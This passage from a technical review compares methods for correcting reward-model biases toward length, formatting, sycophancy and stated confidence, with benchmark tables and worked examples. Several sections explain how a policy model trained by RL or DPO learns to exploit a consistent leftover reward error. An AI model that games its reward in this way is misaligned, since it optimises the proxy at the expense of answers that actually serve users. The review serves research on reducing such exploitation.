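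The assumption is also more plausible for some prompts than others. Huang and colleagues point out that it fails if every prompt asks for the most concise answer possible. It also fails on RewardBench, where the shorter answer is the better one 60% of the time, and about 90% of the time in the difficult chat questions. Any correction that weakens a preference for long answers therefore has an advantage on RewardBench, which may explain some of the gains reported there. The same correction could lower accuracy on a test where the better answer is usually longer.

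### Gains on benchmarks and in training

Huang and colleagues corrected 33 reward models on RewardBench, using the same settings for all 33. Local regression raised the average score by 2.93 points. A variant that subtracted a fixed penalty for length before the regression raised it by 3.11 points, and the few models that got worse lost at most about a point. In theory the two methods should give the same result, because local linear regression absorbs any linear penalty, so the small difference may come from implementation details.

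Correcting for length reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02. It changed many of the choices made by reward models with a strong length bias, but few of those made by models with a weak one. Correcting for Markdown features instead gained 1.86 points.

To test the effect on training, Huang and colleagues used five answers from a policy model to each of about 60,000 prompts. They labelled the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, then trained the policy model on these pairs by DPO. The table shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, in percent, and the average length of the trained model's answers in characters:

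| Policy model and reward model | Win rate: original | Win rate: corrected | Length: original | Length: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 41.8 | 51.4 | 2,404 | 1,867 |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 41.0 | 50.5 | 2,438 | 1,858 |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 62.8 | 69.5 | 2,365 | 1,798 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 63.2 | 70.5 | 2,106 | 1,780 |

These gains are large, but the length-controlled win rate favours the correction. It estimates how the AI judge would choose if both answers had the same length, so leaving out detail that raises the judge's rating only by adding length does not lower a policy model's score.

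Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, ran the same kind of experiment and reported both measures. The correction raised the length-controlled win rate in all four of their runs, by 1 to 5 points, but the ordinary win rate fell in three of them, by as much as 7 points for Gemma-2-9B with FsfairX. Neither measure shows whether the shorter answers are better, since the AI judge may itself be biased toward long answers.

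### Why a fixed penalty is hard to set

A simpler and older correction subtracts the same amount for every character:

corrected reward = r − 0.001 × length.

An answer that is 600 characters longer loses 0.6 points. The effect of this penalty depends on the scale of the scores, which differs greatly between reward models. On RewardBench 2, the average gap between good and bad answers is 10.7 points for one Skywork reward model and 2.8 for one from AllenAI, according to *One Bias After Another*. A 0.6-point penalty would be 6% of the first gap and 21% of the second.

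The right penalty also depends on how much the answers differ in length. About 60% of the pairs on RewardBench differ by less than 600 characters, compared with under 40% on AlpacaEval, so the same penalty has a larger effect on AlpacaEval.

Huang and colleagues found that the length penalty often helped. In the DPO runs that paired Llama-3-8B with GRM and Gemma-2-9B with FsfairX, it came within about 2 points of local regression. But on RewardBench it lowered the average correlation with length only from 0.29 to 0.21, partly because it made some reward models prefer short answers. It had almost no effect on others, such as Eurus-RM-7B. When five language models wrote detailed and concise versions of their answers, their win rates under Eurus-RM-7B varied by 37.8% on a normalised scale with the penalty, compared with 11.8% after local regression. A developer could tune the penalty for each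 reward model and data set, but local regression sets the size of its correction from the scores themselves.

### Length across prompts and within one prompt

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt, so the overall level of scores can vary arbitrarily from prompt to prompt. Local regression on length nevertheless pools answers to many prompts. If prompts that call for long answers happen to have high scores, the fitted curve will show a length bias that is absent when comparing answers to the same prompt.

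Suppose a factual question has answers of 100, 200 and 300 characters, all with a score of 2, and an essay prompt has answers of 1,100, 1,200 and 1,300 characters, all with a score of 5. Length makes no difference within either prompt, but a straight line fitted to all six points rises by about 0.29 points per 100 characters. Subtracting this line removes the overall correlation but gives the shortest answer to each prompt a lead of about 0.6 over the longest. Because best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, the correction introduces a bias towards short answers into its choices.

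Tests on RM-Bench suggest that something like this can happen. RM-Bench pairs every style of correct answer with every style of wrong answer, so correctness is unrelated to length, just as Huang and colleagues assume. Shinoda and colleagues report these accuracies, with the more elaborate style on the correct answer in the easy comparisons and on the wrong one in the hard:

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
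|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2 billion parameters) | None | 86.7 | 45.7 | 68.0 |
| | Fixed penalty | 84.0 | 51.3 | 68.9 |
| | Local regression | 69.5 | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| | Fixed penalty | 82.4 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| | Local regression | 59.6 | 80.1 | 71.3 |

Local regression worked almost exactly as intended for GRM, making the reward model about equally accurate whichever answer was plainer. After the correction, FsfairX was 20 points more accurate when the correct answer was the plainer one than when it wasn't, so it now seems to favour plain answers. Differences between prompts are one possible cause, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this. Overall accuracy didn't change, because losses on easy comparisons cancelled gains on hard ones.

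A developer can avoid the problem by fitting the curve to differences between answers to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues did something similar when they corrected GPT-4's verdicts as a judge. They predicted the margin between two answers from the difference in their lengths.

### Deleting a direction from the activations

*One Bias After Another* corrects the reward model's activations instead of its scores. Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. The model computes the reward from the vector h of its activations at the last token. The method looks for a direction in the space of these vectors that corresponds to verbosity.

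To find it, the researchers had a language model rewrite correct solutions to school mathematics problems at much greater length, from 171 words to 477 on average. They averaged the vectors of the long solutions, subtracted the average for the short ones, and scaled the result to length one. This gives the direction p. They then removed each answer's component along p, an operation called projection:

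h′ = h − (p · h) p.

If the output layer computes the reward as a weighted sum w · h, the correction subtracts (p · h)(w · p) from it. The first factor measures how strongly the reward model represents the answer as verbose, and the second measures how much the reward increases per unit of p · h. Suppose w · p is 0.4, and p · h is 3 for a long answer and 1 for a short one. The long answer loses 1.2 points and the short one loses 0.4, so the margin shifts by 0.8 towards the short answer.

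The projection depends on how the reward model represents the answer, so two answers with the same number of characters can receive different corrections. Both solutions in each training pair answer the same question, so differences between questions largely cancel out of p.

Of the five reward models tested, an older one based on DeBERTa showed the classic length bias, while several newer ones had the opposite bias. The DeBERTa model preferred a correct solution to a wrong one 49.5% of the time when the correct solution was concise, and 83.7% when it was verbose. After the projection, the figures were 45.8% and 46.6%, so the length bias was gone but the model couldn't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

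#### The best-of-64 test

The same paper compares projection with local regression in best-of-N. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt. The researchers fitted both corrections on 293 prompts and tested them on 512 others. For projection, they found a new direction p from the longest and shortest answers to each of the 293 prompts.

Local regression worked by its own standard, reducing the average correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. Within each prompt's 64 answers, the picture was different:

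| Reward model | Correlation within prompts: original | Projection | Local regression | Win rate: projection | Win rate: local regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI, based on Llama | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork, based on Llama | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.07 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork, based on Qwen3-8B | 0.07 | 0.03 | −0.14 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
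| Skywork, based on Qwen3-0.6B | 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.23 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

The win rates compare each correction's choices with those of the uncorrected reward model, again adjusted for length. Local regression reversed the preference for long answers in all three Skywork models, as expected from the essay prompt example. Projection brought the length preference closer to zero than local regression did for four of the five reward models. It also had the higher win rate for four of the five, but with the AllenAI model it did clearly worse than no correction.

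On GSM8K, where the researchers could check the chosen answers, projection raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, while local regression lowered it to 61.2%. The whole gain from projection came from DeBERTa, whose accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the other four reward models changed by more than 0.2 points. For a modern reward model with little length bias within prompts, projection seems better than local regression mainly because it does less damage.

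#### Biases that one direction doesn't capture

Projection also corrects reward models' bias against expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and projection reduced that drop to about zero.

This correction fails for sycophancy, a preference for answers that agree with the user. Removing the direction for agreement from the Skywork model based on Qwen3-8B cut its agreement with users' wrong suggestions on BigBench, a collection of varied tasks, from 36.5% to 16.0%. But when the user was right and the model had been wrong, the model's acceptance of the suggestion also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The model evidently represents harmful and helpful agreement in much the same way, so removing the direction reduces both.

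### Editing neurons and sparse features

Shinoda and colleagues edit individual neurons. They measure five features of 500 answer pairs from RewardBench: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They then find the neurons whose activations rise or fall most consistently with each feature, and fix those activations at their median values so that they are the same for every answer.

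The edits apply to less than 2% of neurons and have small effects. GRM's accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons rose from 45.7% to 47.6%, while its accuracy on the easy ones fell by half a point. FsfairX's accuracy changed by less than a point on both.

DPO with the edited FsfairX still gave better policy models, with win rates 1.5 to 2.4 points higher by either measure. A weaker bias is unlikely to explain this, because the longer answer won 63.2% of the time in FsfairX's preference labels before the edit and 63.4% after it, and the shares for the other four features changed by little more than a point. The improvement may come from another effect of the edit, or from chance.

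In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used existing sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B to correct six reward models based on it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as the asterisks that mark bold text, whereas a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The team generated 500 answers in two versions that differed only in Markdown, and picked the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the difference. Setting those features to zero raised accuracy on the hard comparisons by 7.3 points on average and lowered it by 5.1 on the easy ones. When both answers had the same style, accuracy fell by 1 point.

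Features found in one reward model can make another less accurate on average. Features from a Skywork model raised the hard accuracy of a Tulu reward model from 33.9% to 62.3%, but lowered its easy accuracy from 91.9% to 54.2% and its average from 66.5% to 60.0%.

Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain activations, without an autoencoder. Average accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%, and they conclude that effective debiasing requires sparse features. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it subtracted the same vector from every answer, including plain ones with no Markdown to remove. It also did so in early layers, and later layers can magnify the disturbance. Projection subtracts only the component that each answer has, and does so just before the output.

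### Changing the training data

A reward model learns its biases from preference data, so a developer can also change the data and retrain. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They first measured each bias with counterfactual pairs, two versions of an answer that differ mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites to avoid mistaking the effects of rewriting for effects of the feature.

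Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, four reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of the pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this miscalibration, but the disagreement rate measures only which answer wins, not whether the reward margin matches the share of votes. Across the five features, the average correlation between a feature and people's choices was −0.12, while the average correlation with a reward model's choices was +0.36. The training data contained weaker forms of some of these preferences. For example, when only one of two answers used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time.

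To correct the reward model, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They left the chosen answer unchanged and still labeled it as better. If the feature doesn't improve the rejected answer, this label is right, and the reward model learns from the pair not to give a higher score for the feature. The researchers also added ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena so that the training data would not become too unusual.

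After training on these pairs, disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, and the average RewardBench score hardly changed. The improvement was uneven:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

With 100 pairs per feature, changes of 3 or 4 points may be due to chance, but there is a good reason for the difference between the top and bottom rows. The new pairs penalise a feature wherever it appears, so they help only if the reward model overrates that feature to begin with. The reward models favoured vagueness and jargon far more than people did, but they favoured lists about as much as people did, and sycophancy slightly less.

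Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, keep the original pairs and change the training objective. They train a second network to predict a labelled feature of each pair, such as which answer is longer, from the reward model's activations, and train the reward model to make that prediction difficult. They argue that earlier training methods, which penalise only linear correlation, miss more complex biases. For example, if answers of 100, 500 and 900 characters score 2, 0 and 2, reward and length are uncorrelated even though length affects the score. Local regression would also remove this pattern, because it can fit a curve.

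#### Reweighting pairs without naming a feature

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, reweight a reward model's training pairs without specifying length or format. They estimate how giving each of 74,508 pairs more weight would change the model's loss on the easy, normal and hard comparisons of RM-Bench. They then choose weights that should lower the loss on the hard comparisons and raise it on the easy ones, and retrain the model with them. About 5% of the pairs get a negative weight, which they implement by swapping the preferred and rejected answers.

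In a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on hard comparisons and fell by 14.0 on easy ones, while the overall average hardly changed. On chat, its accuracy went from 90.5% on easy comparisons and 29.9% on hard ones to about 66% on both.

The largest loss was on safety prompts that a model should answer, where easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Length does indicate quality on these prompts, because the right answer is a full reply and the wrong one is often a short refusal. Wang and colleagues traced much of the loss to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. An average over all prompts would have hidden this exception to the rule that length is irrelevant.

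### What a developer has to know in advance

Local regression needs the least preparation but relies on the strongest assumption. The other methods replace some of that assumption with matched answers, labels or a benchmark:

| Method | What it requires | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length penalty | A penalty suited to the reward scale and the lengths of the answers | Every feature except length, and effects of length that don't follow a straight line |
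| Local regression | A countable feature that is unrelated to quality, and a batch of scored answers | Biases that differ between prompts |
| Projection | Answers to the same prompt with more and less of the feature | Biases that share a direction with useful information, such as sycophancy |
| Neuron editing | Countable features and labelled pairs for choosing how many neurons to edit | Biases spread over many neurons |
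| SteerRM | Matched answers and a sparse autoencoder for the base model | Biases that no small set of dictionary features represents |
| Counterfactual pairs | A list of features that the reward model overrates, and retraining | Features that nobody listed |
| Reweighting | A benchmark that varies the relevant style, and retraining | Biases that the benchmark doesn't test |

Even with a complete list of features, the corrections wouldn't be independent, because features tend to occur together. Huang and colleagues gained 2.58 points on RewardBench by correcting for length and Markdown at the same time, less than the 2.93 they gained by correcting for length alone. Removing one bias can also strengthen another. When Shinoda and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B with the uncorrected GRM, its answers contained 0.50 exclamation marks on average. The average was 0.66 with a fixed length penalty and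 0.62 with local regression, although both corrections made the answers shorter.

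## When a correction goes too far

The length corrections that Shinoda and colleagues tested made a policy model's answers shorter, but the answers also gained exclamation marks. A correction can go wrong in this way even if it removes the bias its designers had in mind. It can also reverse the bias, so that padding lowers a score it used to raise, or remove a preference that people really have. Each failure has its own symptom:

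| What goes wrong | What a test would find |
|---|---|
| The bias changes sign | People are indifferent between two versions of an answer with the same content, but the reward model now favours the version without the feature. |
| A difference that people value disappears | People still choose the longer or better formatted answer on some prompts, and the reward model no longer agrees with them there. |
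| The penalty moves to a correlated feature | The reward model is neutral about the corrected feature, but its scores for another feature have become less accurate. |

Correlated features cause trouble even in a simple case. Suppose a reward model gives 0.8 points for headings and nothing for length. In some data set, nearly all long answers have headings and nearly all short ones lack them, so the average reward is almost 0.8 points higher for long answers. A developer who takes this for length bias subtracts 0.8 from every long answer:

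| Answer | Original reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Long, with headings | 0.8 | 0 |
| Long, without headings | 0 | −0.8 |
| Short, with headings | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Short, without headings | 0 | 0 |

The average reward no longer depends on length. But headings still add 0.8 points at any given length, and long answers without headings now carry a penalty for no reason. *One Bias After Another* gives correlations like this one between length and headings as a plausible reason why a correction along a single direction may redirect a bias instead of removing it.

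### Reward models that penalise long answers

In the same paper's GSM8K test, several newer reward models had a reversed length bias. Padding a correct solution made these models less likely to score it above a wrong one. The wrong solutions averaged 184 words and the padded ones 477, so some wrong solutions scored higher only because they were shorter.

The developers of the newer models had curated their training data to avoid a preference for long answers, and the researchers conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. The experiment can't prove this because it didn't include the same reward model trained without the curation. Some dislike of padding is reasonable, since few people want 477 words where 171 would do, but it becomes an error when it outweighs correctness.

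Overall correlations can hide this error. Across the answers in RewardBench 2, the rewards of Skywork's Llama-based model correlated with length at +0.27, which looks like the usual bias toward longer answers. A developer who saw only that figure might have subtracted points for length and increased the penalty on verbose correct solutions. The projection method, which took its direction from matched solutions, raised the correlation slightly, to 0.31. For DeBERTa, it lowered the correlation from 0.61 to 0.07.

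### How strongly to correct

Projection can also run at partial or excessive strength. With a strength α, the activations h become

h′ = h − α (p · h) p,

where p is the direction to remove. At α = 1, nothing along p remains. At α = 0.5, half of it remains, and at α = 1.5, the same amount remains with the opposite sign.

*One Bias After Another* varied α in a test of stated confidence. For each question, the researchers recorded whether the reward model scored the right answer highest, and whether it preferred that answer with a statement of low, medium or high confidence. A good reward model would favour high confidence on questions it gets right and low confidence on the others. The table shows the correlation between the two measurements:

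| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, based on Qwen3-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork, based on Qwen3-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI, based on Llama | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork, based on Llama | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

For the Qwen3-8B model, applying the correction at full strength doubled the correlation, but increasing the strength to 1.5 eliminated it. The stronger correction could have reversed the bias, since a reward model that favours low confidence on every question is as uninformative as one that always favours high confidence.

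Applying the projection at full strength (α = 1) cut the correlation by more than half in both Llama-based models. Their preference for confident statements already tracked correctness fairly well, so the projection probably removed useful information along with the bias. Using α = 1 for every model would have substantially improved two of these reward models and damaged two others.

### Wrong agreement and right agreement

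For sycophancy, the researchers found no linear correction that reduced agreement with wrong suggestions without making something else worse. In the Qwen3-8B model, projection reduced agreement with both wrong suggestions and suggestions that corrected the model's mistakes. Before projection, the model accepted the corrective suggestions about 20 percentage points more often than the wrong ones. That difference, the useful part of its agreement, fell to less than 1 point.

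Measuring only wrong agreement would make this correction look like a success. The uncorrected reward models also show why both rates matter. These figures cover questions that each model answered correctly without a suggestion:

| Reward model | Agrees when the user is right | Agrees when the user is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, based on Qwen3-8B | 96% | 24% |
| Skywork, based on Llama | 89% | 31% |
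| Skywork, based on Qwen3-0.6B | 84% | 43% |
| AllenAI, based on Llama | 99.6% | 58% |
| DeBERTa | 60% | 63% |

A reward model that ignored the user's suggestions would score 100% and 0% here, because it could already identify the correct answers. But it would also ignore correct suggestions on other questions that it gets wrong. A better correction would make agreement depend on whether the suggestion is plausible, which subtracting one direction can't do.

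### Emoji and bold text in CHARM

CHARM may also have overcorrected, but its published results don't show whether it did. Before the offset, the training data contained 357 emoji in preferred answers and 150 in rejected ones, a ratio of 2.38. Afterwards, the counts were 193 and 313, a ratio of 0.61. The ratio for bold text fell from 1.24 to 0.87. Zhu and colleagues call this a reversal and present it as evidence that the method reduces reliance on such patterns.

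Whether it was a repair depends on how often people choose the answers that contain emoji, which the paper doesn't measure. The share of emoji in preferred answers fell from 70% to 38%. Here is how three possible human baselines would compare:

| Share of emoji in the answers people prefer | Error before | Error after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 32 points too high | None | Repair |
| 50% | 20 points too high | 12 points too low | Overshoot, but closer than before |
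| 60% | 10 points too high | 22 points too low | Worse than before |

The break-even point is about 54% for emoji and about 51% for bold text. The correction moved bold text from 55% to 47%, so if people's own share were even slightly above 51%, the corrected labels would be further from it than the original labels were.

The share of emoji that appear in preferred answers might not be 50% even if people don't care about emoji. If all the emoji came from SimPO, and people preferred SimPO's answers 42% of the time for other reasons, that share would be 42%. The corrected share of 38% would then be close to right, since a share based on about 500 emoji has a margin of error of at least 4 points. Votes on pairs of answers that differ only in their emoji would separate people's taste for emoji from their opinion of SimPO.

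### When people want a longer answer

Removing all influence of length overcorrects if people sometimes want long answers. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that how long an answer people want depends on the question. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old usually wants some detail, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct answer.

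Their reward model, ALBM, produces a quality score, a length score and a weight that depends only on the prompt:

reward = quality score + weight(prompt) × length score.

Training pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's correlation with length towards one. Suppose a long and a short answer have equal quality scores, and length scores of 1.5 and 0.5. The long answer leads by 1 point if the length score has a weight of 1, and by 0.1 points if the weight is 0.1.

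Bu and colleagues compared ALBM with two earlier corrections on WebGPT, a set of human comparisons. Bal changes the training data, and Odin learns separate scores for quality and length, then discards the length score. The researchers called pairs length-sensitive or length-neutral according to how the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers compared:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Errors on length-neutral pairs | Errors on length-sensitive pairs |
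|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64% | 19% |
| Bal | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37% | 44% |
| Odin | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39% | 45% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 47% | 30% |

Bal and Odin reduced errors on length-neutral pairs but more than doubled them on length-sensitive ones, and their overall accuracy fell. ALBM kept more of the useful preference for length, but its 1-point gain over the uncorrected model could be due to chance. The two categories also depend on which answer people chose, so the error rates don't directly show whether ALBM can recognise from a prompt alone that a user wants detail. A separate test on four discussion forums is better evidence that it can, because ALBM relied more on length in forums where human ratings depended on it more.

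The researchers then trained policy models by reinforcement learning and had GPT-4o compare their answers with those of a policy model trained on the uncorrected rewards. Lengths are relative to the starting model, and the remaining comparisons were ties:

| Reward model | Change in answer length | Wins and losses, all prompts | Wins and losses, length-sensitive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | +32% | – | – |
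| Bal | −37% | 25% and 45% | 20% and 56% |
| Odin | +4% | 28% and 31% | 26% and 40% |
| ALBM | +15% | 37% and 28% | 40% and 30% |

Bal's policy model wrote much shorter answers than the starting model did, a warning sign that its correction had gone too far. GPT-4o may be biased towards long answers, which would explain some of Bal's losses but not ALBM's wins, because ALBM's answers were shorter than those of the uncorrected policy model. Bu and colleagues caution that they saw policy models exploit length with some of the models and data sets they tried, but not all.

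#### A curved length bias

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adapts the correction to the shape of the bias instead of to the prompt. Its method, FiMi-RM, trains a small network to predict the reward from length alone, then trains the reward model to give rewards that are uncorrelated with that prediction. The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly.

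A straight-line length penalty overcorrects when the bias toward longer answers levels off. Suppose the bias adds 1 point over the first 100 tokens and nothing after that. A penalty of 1 point per 100 tokens cancels the bias up to 100 tokens but keeps growing, so a 300-token answer scores 2 points below an equally good 100-token answer.

Zhao and colleagues tested FiMi-RM on Anthropic's comparisons, in which people preferred the longer answer 58% of the time. The last column is an estimate from the two accuracies:

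| Reward model | Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | Accuracy when they preferred the shorter one | How often the model picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, uncorrected | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |
| Gemma-2-9B, uncorrected | 80.9% | 47.6% | 69% |
| Gemma-2-9B, FiMi-RM | 69.1% | 66.4% | 54% |

The researchers treat similar accuracy in the first two columns as a sign of success. But if people really favour longer answers slightly, the better target is their own rate of 58%. By that standard, the Qwen model is almost exactly right and the Gemma model is slightly overcorrected, even though its accuracies are more equal. This check is rough because it ignores the size of the margins.

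The corrected rewards also produced better policy models. After DPO, answers were about 30% shorter, yet the win rate, unadjusted for length, rose from 61.7% to 67.3% for Qwen and from 59.8% to 61.6% for Gemma. Most of the lost text was therefore unnecessary, at least by the AI judge's ratings. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether people's preferences are entirely independent of length, since people often favour thorough explanations and some ask for long answers. FiMi-RM applies the same curve to requests for long answers as to all others.

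### How training magnifies a small error

Suppose a correction overshoots slightly and leaves a penalty of 0.2 points per 100 words. A 400-word answer then scores 0.6 points lower than an equally good 100-word answer. The predicted chance that people prefer the shorter answer becomes 65% instead of 50%, which is a modest error. On a benchmark, this error changes which answer wins only when the longer one should have led by less than 0.6 points.

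Reinforcement learning can turn the same error into a near-certainty. The optimal policy model multiplies the odds of the short answer against the long one by exp(0.6/β), where β is the penalty for moving away from the starting model:

| β | Factor by which the odds of the short answer grow |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 403 |
| 0.05 | About 163,000 |

At β = 0.1, the exponent is 6. If the starting model wrote both answers equally often, the optimal model would write the short one about 400 times as often as the long one. If the starting model wrote the long answer ten times as often, the optimal model would still write the short one about 40 times as often.

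Real training stops well before the optimum, but a policy model can still easily learn to exploit a consistent error. A leftover length penalty raises the reward for brevity on every prompt, so the model can increase its reward by writing less everywhere. No general habit would let it exploit random errors, because they favour the long answer on some prompts and the short one on others.

Even a small error can do harm because DPO ignores the size of the margins. If two answers are equally good, the short one becomes the preferred answer whether it leads by 0.6 or by 0.01. For answers of unequal quality, suppose the true margins between 400-word and 100-word answers are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The short answer should be preferred in half the pairs, but the leftover penalty of 0.6 raises its share to 72.6%.

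If a policy model could distinguish these answers only by length, it would fit that share with a margin of ln(0.726/0.274) ≈ 0.97, which is larger than the original error of 0.6. At β = 0.1, the odds would change by a factor of more than 16,000. If the model could also distinguish the answers by quality, it would fit some of the labels through quality instead, but the labels don't record which wins were narrow.

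Experiments support the direction of the effect this argument predicts better than its exact size. In Bu and colleagues' tests, Bal's correlation with length was negative and only a fifth as strong as the uncorrected model's positive correlation, yet training with Bal changed the length of the policy model's answers by a similar amount. Odin's correlation was also slightly negative, but its policy model's answers became slightly longer. The overall correlation is evidently too crude to predict how the remaining error will affect the policy model.

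### Ties as a safeguard

A developer who finds that a reward model still prefers longer answers could add training pairs in which the shorter answer is always preferred. Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual pairs of this kind, and the model's disagreement with people rose for two of their five features. The loss on such pairs keeps falling as the penalty for the feature grows, so nothing stops training once the preference reaches zero.

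*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes training on ties instead. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in some irrelevant feature, with the winner chosen at random. The loss function stays the same.

Suppose the model scores a padded answer 1 point above its concise version. A label favouring the padded answer widens this lead with a strength of only 0.27, because the model already gives that result a probability of 0.73, while a label against it narrows the lead with a strength of 0.73. With equal numbers of both labels, the lead shrinks. If an earlier correction has overshot and the padded answer trails by 1 point, the same labels raise its score relative to the concise version. The effects of the two labels cancel only when both answers have the same score.

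#### Why balanced data is not enough

Moya and colleagues describe two ways a model learns from ordinary preference data to rely on an irrelevant feature. Preferred responses may have more of the feature on average, or differences in the feature may correlate with differences in quality. Removing the average difference does not remove the correlation, and *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) acknowledges this limit of its own method.

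The correlation can even create a reversed bias. Suppose a data set contains equal numbers of two kinds of pairs:

| Winner's lead in quality | Winner's extra length | Margin from quality alone | Margin with a length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

Winners and losers have the same average length. If the reward is 2 × quality, the margins are 4 and 2. Subtracting 1 point per unit of length makes both margins 3. This lowers the total loss, because widening the narrow margin reduces the loss more than narrowing the wide one increases it. Moya and colleagues' approximation for small margins gives the same 2 to −1 ratio of quality weight to length weight. A developer who balanced the lengths of winners and losers to remove a length bias would instead have created a length penalty.

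This happens because the better answer always wins in the example. If people's votes followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and depended only on quality, the two effects would cancel and length would get no weight. Majority votes and reward model labels are more one-sided than that, so the two effects aren't guaranteed to cancel.

More data of the same kind doesn't help either. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper, describes a test with a small neural network in which the irrelevant features pointed to the wrong choice. Accuracy stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% at 32,000 pairs.

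In the simplest version of the theory, ties shrink the weight on an irrelevant feature to at most this fraction of its former size:

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)σ²).

Here α is the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, λ is the average squared difference in the feature among ordinary pairs, and σ² is the same average among ties. If σ² is five times λ, making 10% of the data ties reduces the weight to 64% of its value without ties, and making 30% ties reduces it to 32%. The weight approaches zero only as ordinary pairs disappear, so some reliance on the feature remains.

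#### Hotels and diamonds

To test ties on a language model, Moya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by DPO to choose between two invented hotels. The better hotel depended on features such as price, distance and rating. Irrelevant details such as lobby size and the number of employees went along with quality in the training data:

| Training data | Test data like the training data | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
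|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Ties improved results on both difficult tests without worsening them on the ordinary one. Accuracy was higher with the correlation reversed than with it removed. A leftover preference for large lobbies can't explain that difference, so the test sets may also differ in difficulty.

A model learns nothing from a tie if it already gives both answers the same score. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a model on ordinary pairs first, then chooses the ties whose two answers it scores furthest apart. In a new version of the hotel task, training on 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy when the correlation was reversed, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties.

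A second task is closer to the emoji problem in CHARM. The researchers took pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer and inserted small blue diamonds, usually more in the safe one. Their ties compared a safe answer with a copy without diamonds. When the unsafe answer had more diamonds, accuracy was 68.4% with 500 selected ties and 59.3% with 500 random ones. Using all 2,000 ties raised it to 75.5%, but accuracy on data like the training data fell from 96.1% to 92.6%, because the diamonds had been a helpful clue there.

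The researchers also measured the remaining reliance directly, as the average squared margin between held-out answers with and without diamonds. It fell from 20.7 to 0.70 with all the ties, or from a typical margin of 4.5 points to 0.84. At this experiment's β of 0.1, a margin of 0.84 still means that training changed the odds between the two versions by a factor of more than 4,000. Squaring also removes the sign, so this measure can't distinguish a remaining preference for diamonds from a new preference against them. The average signed margin would show which it is.

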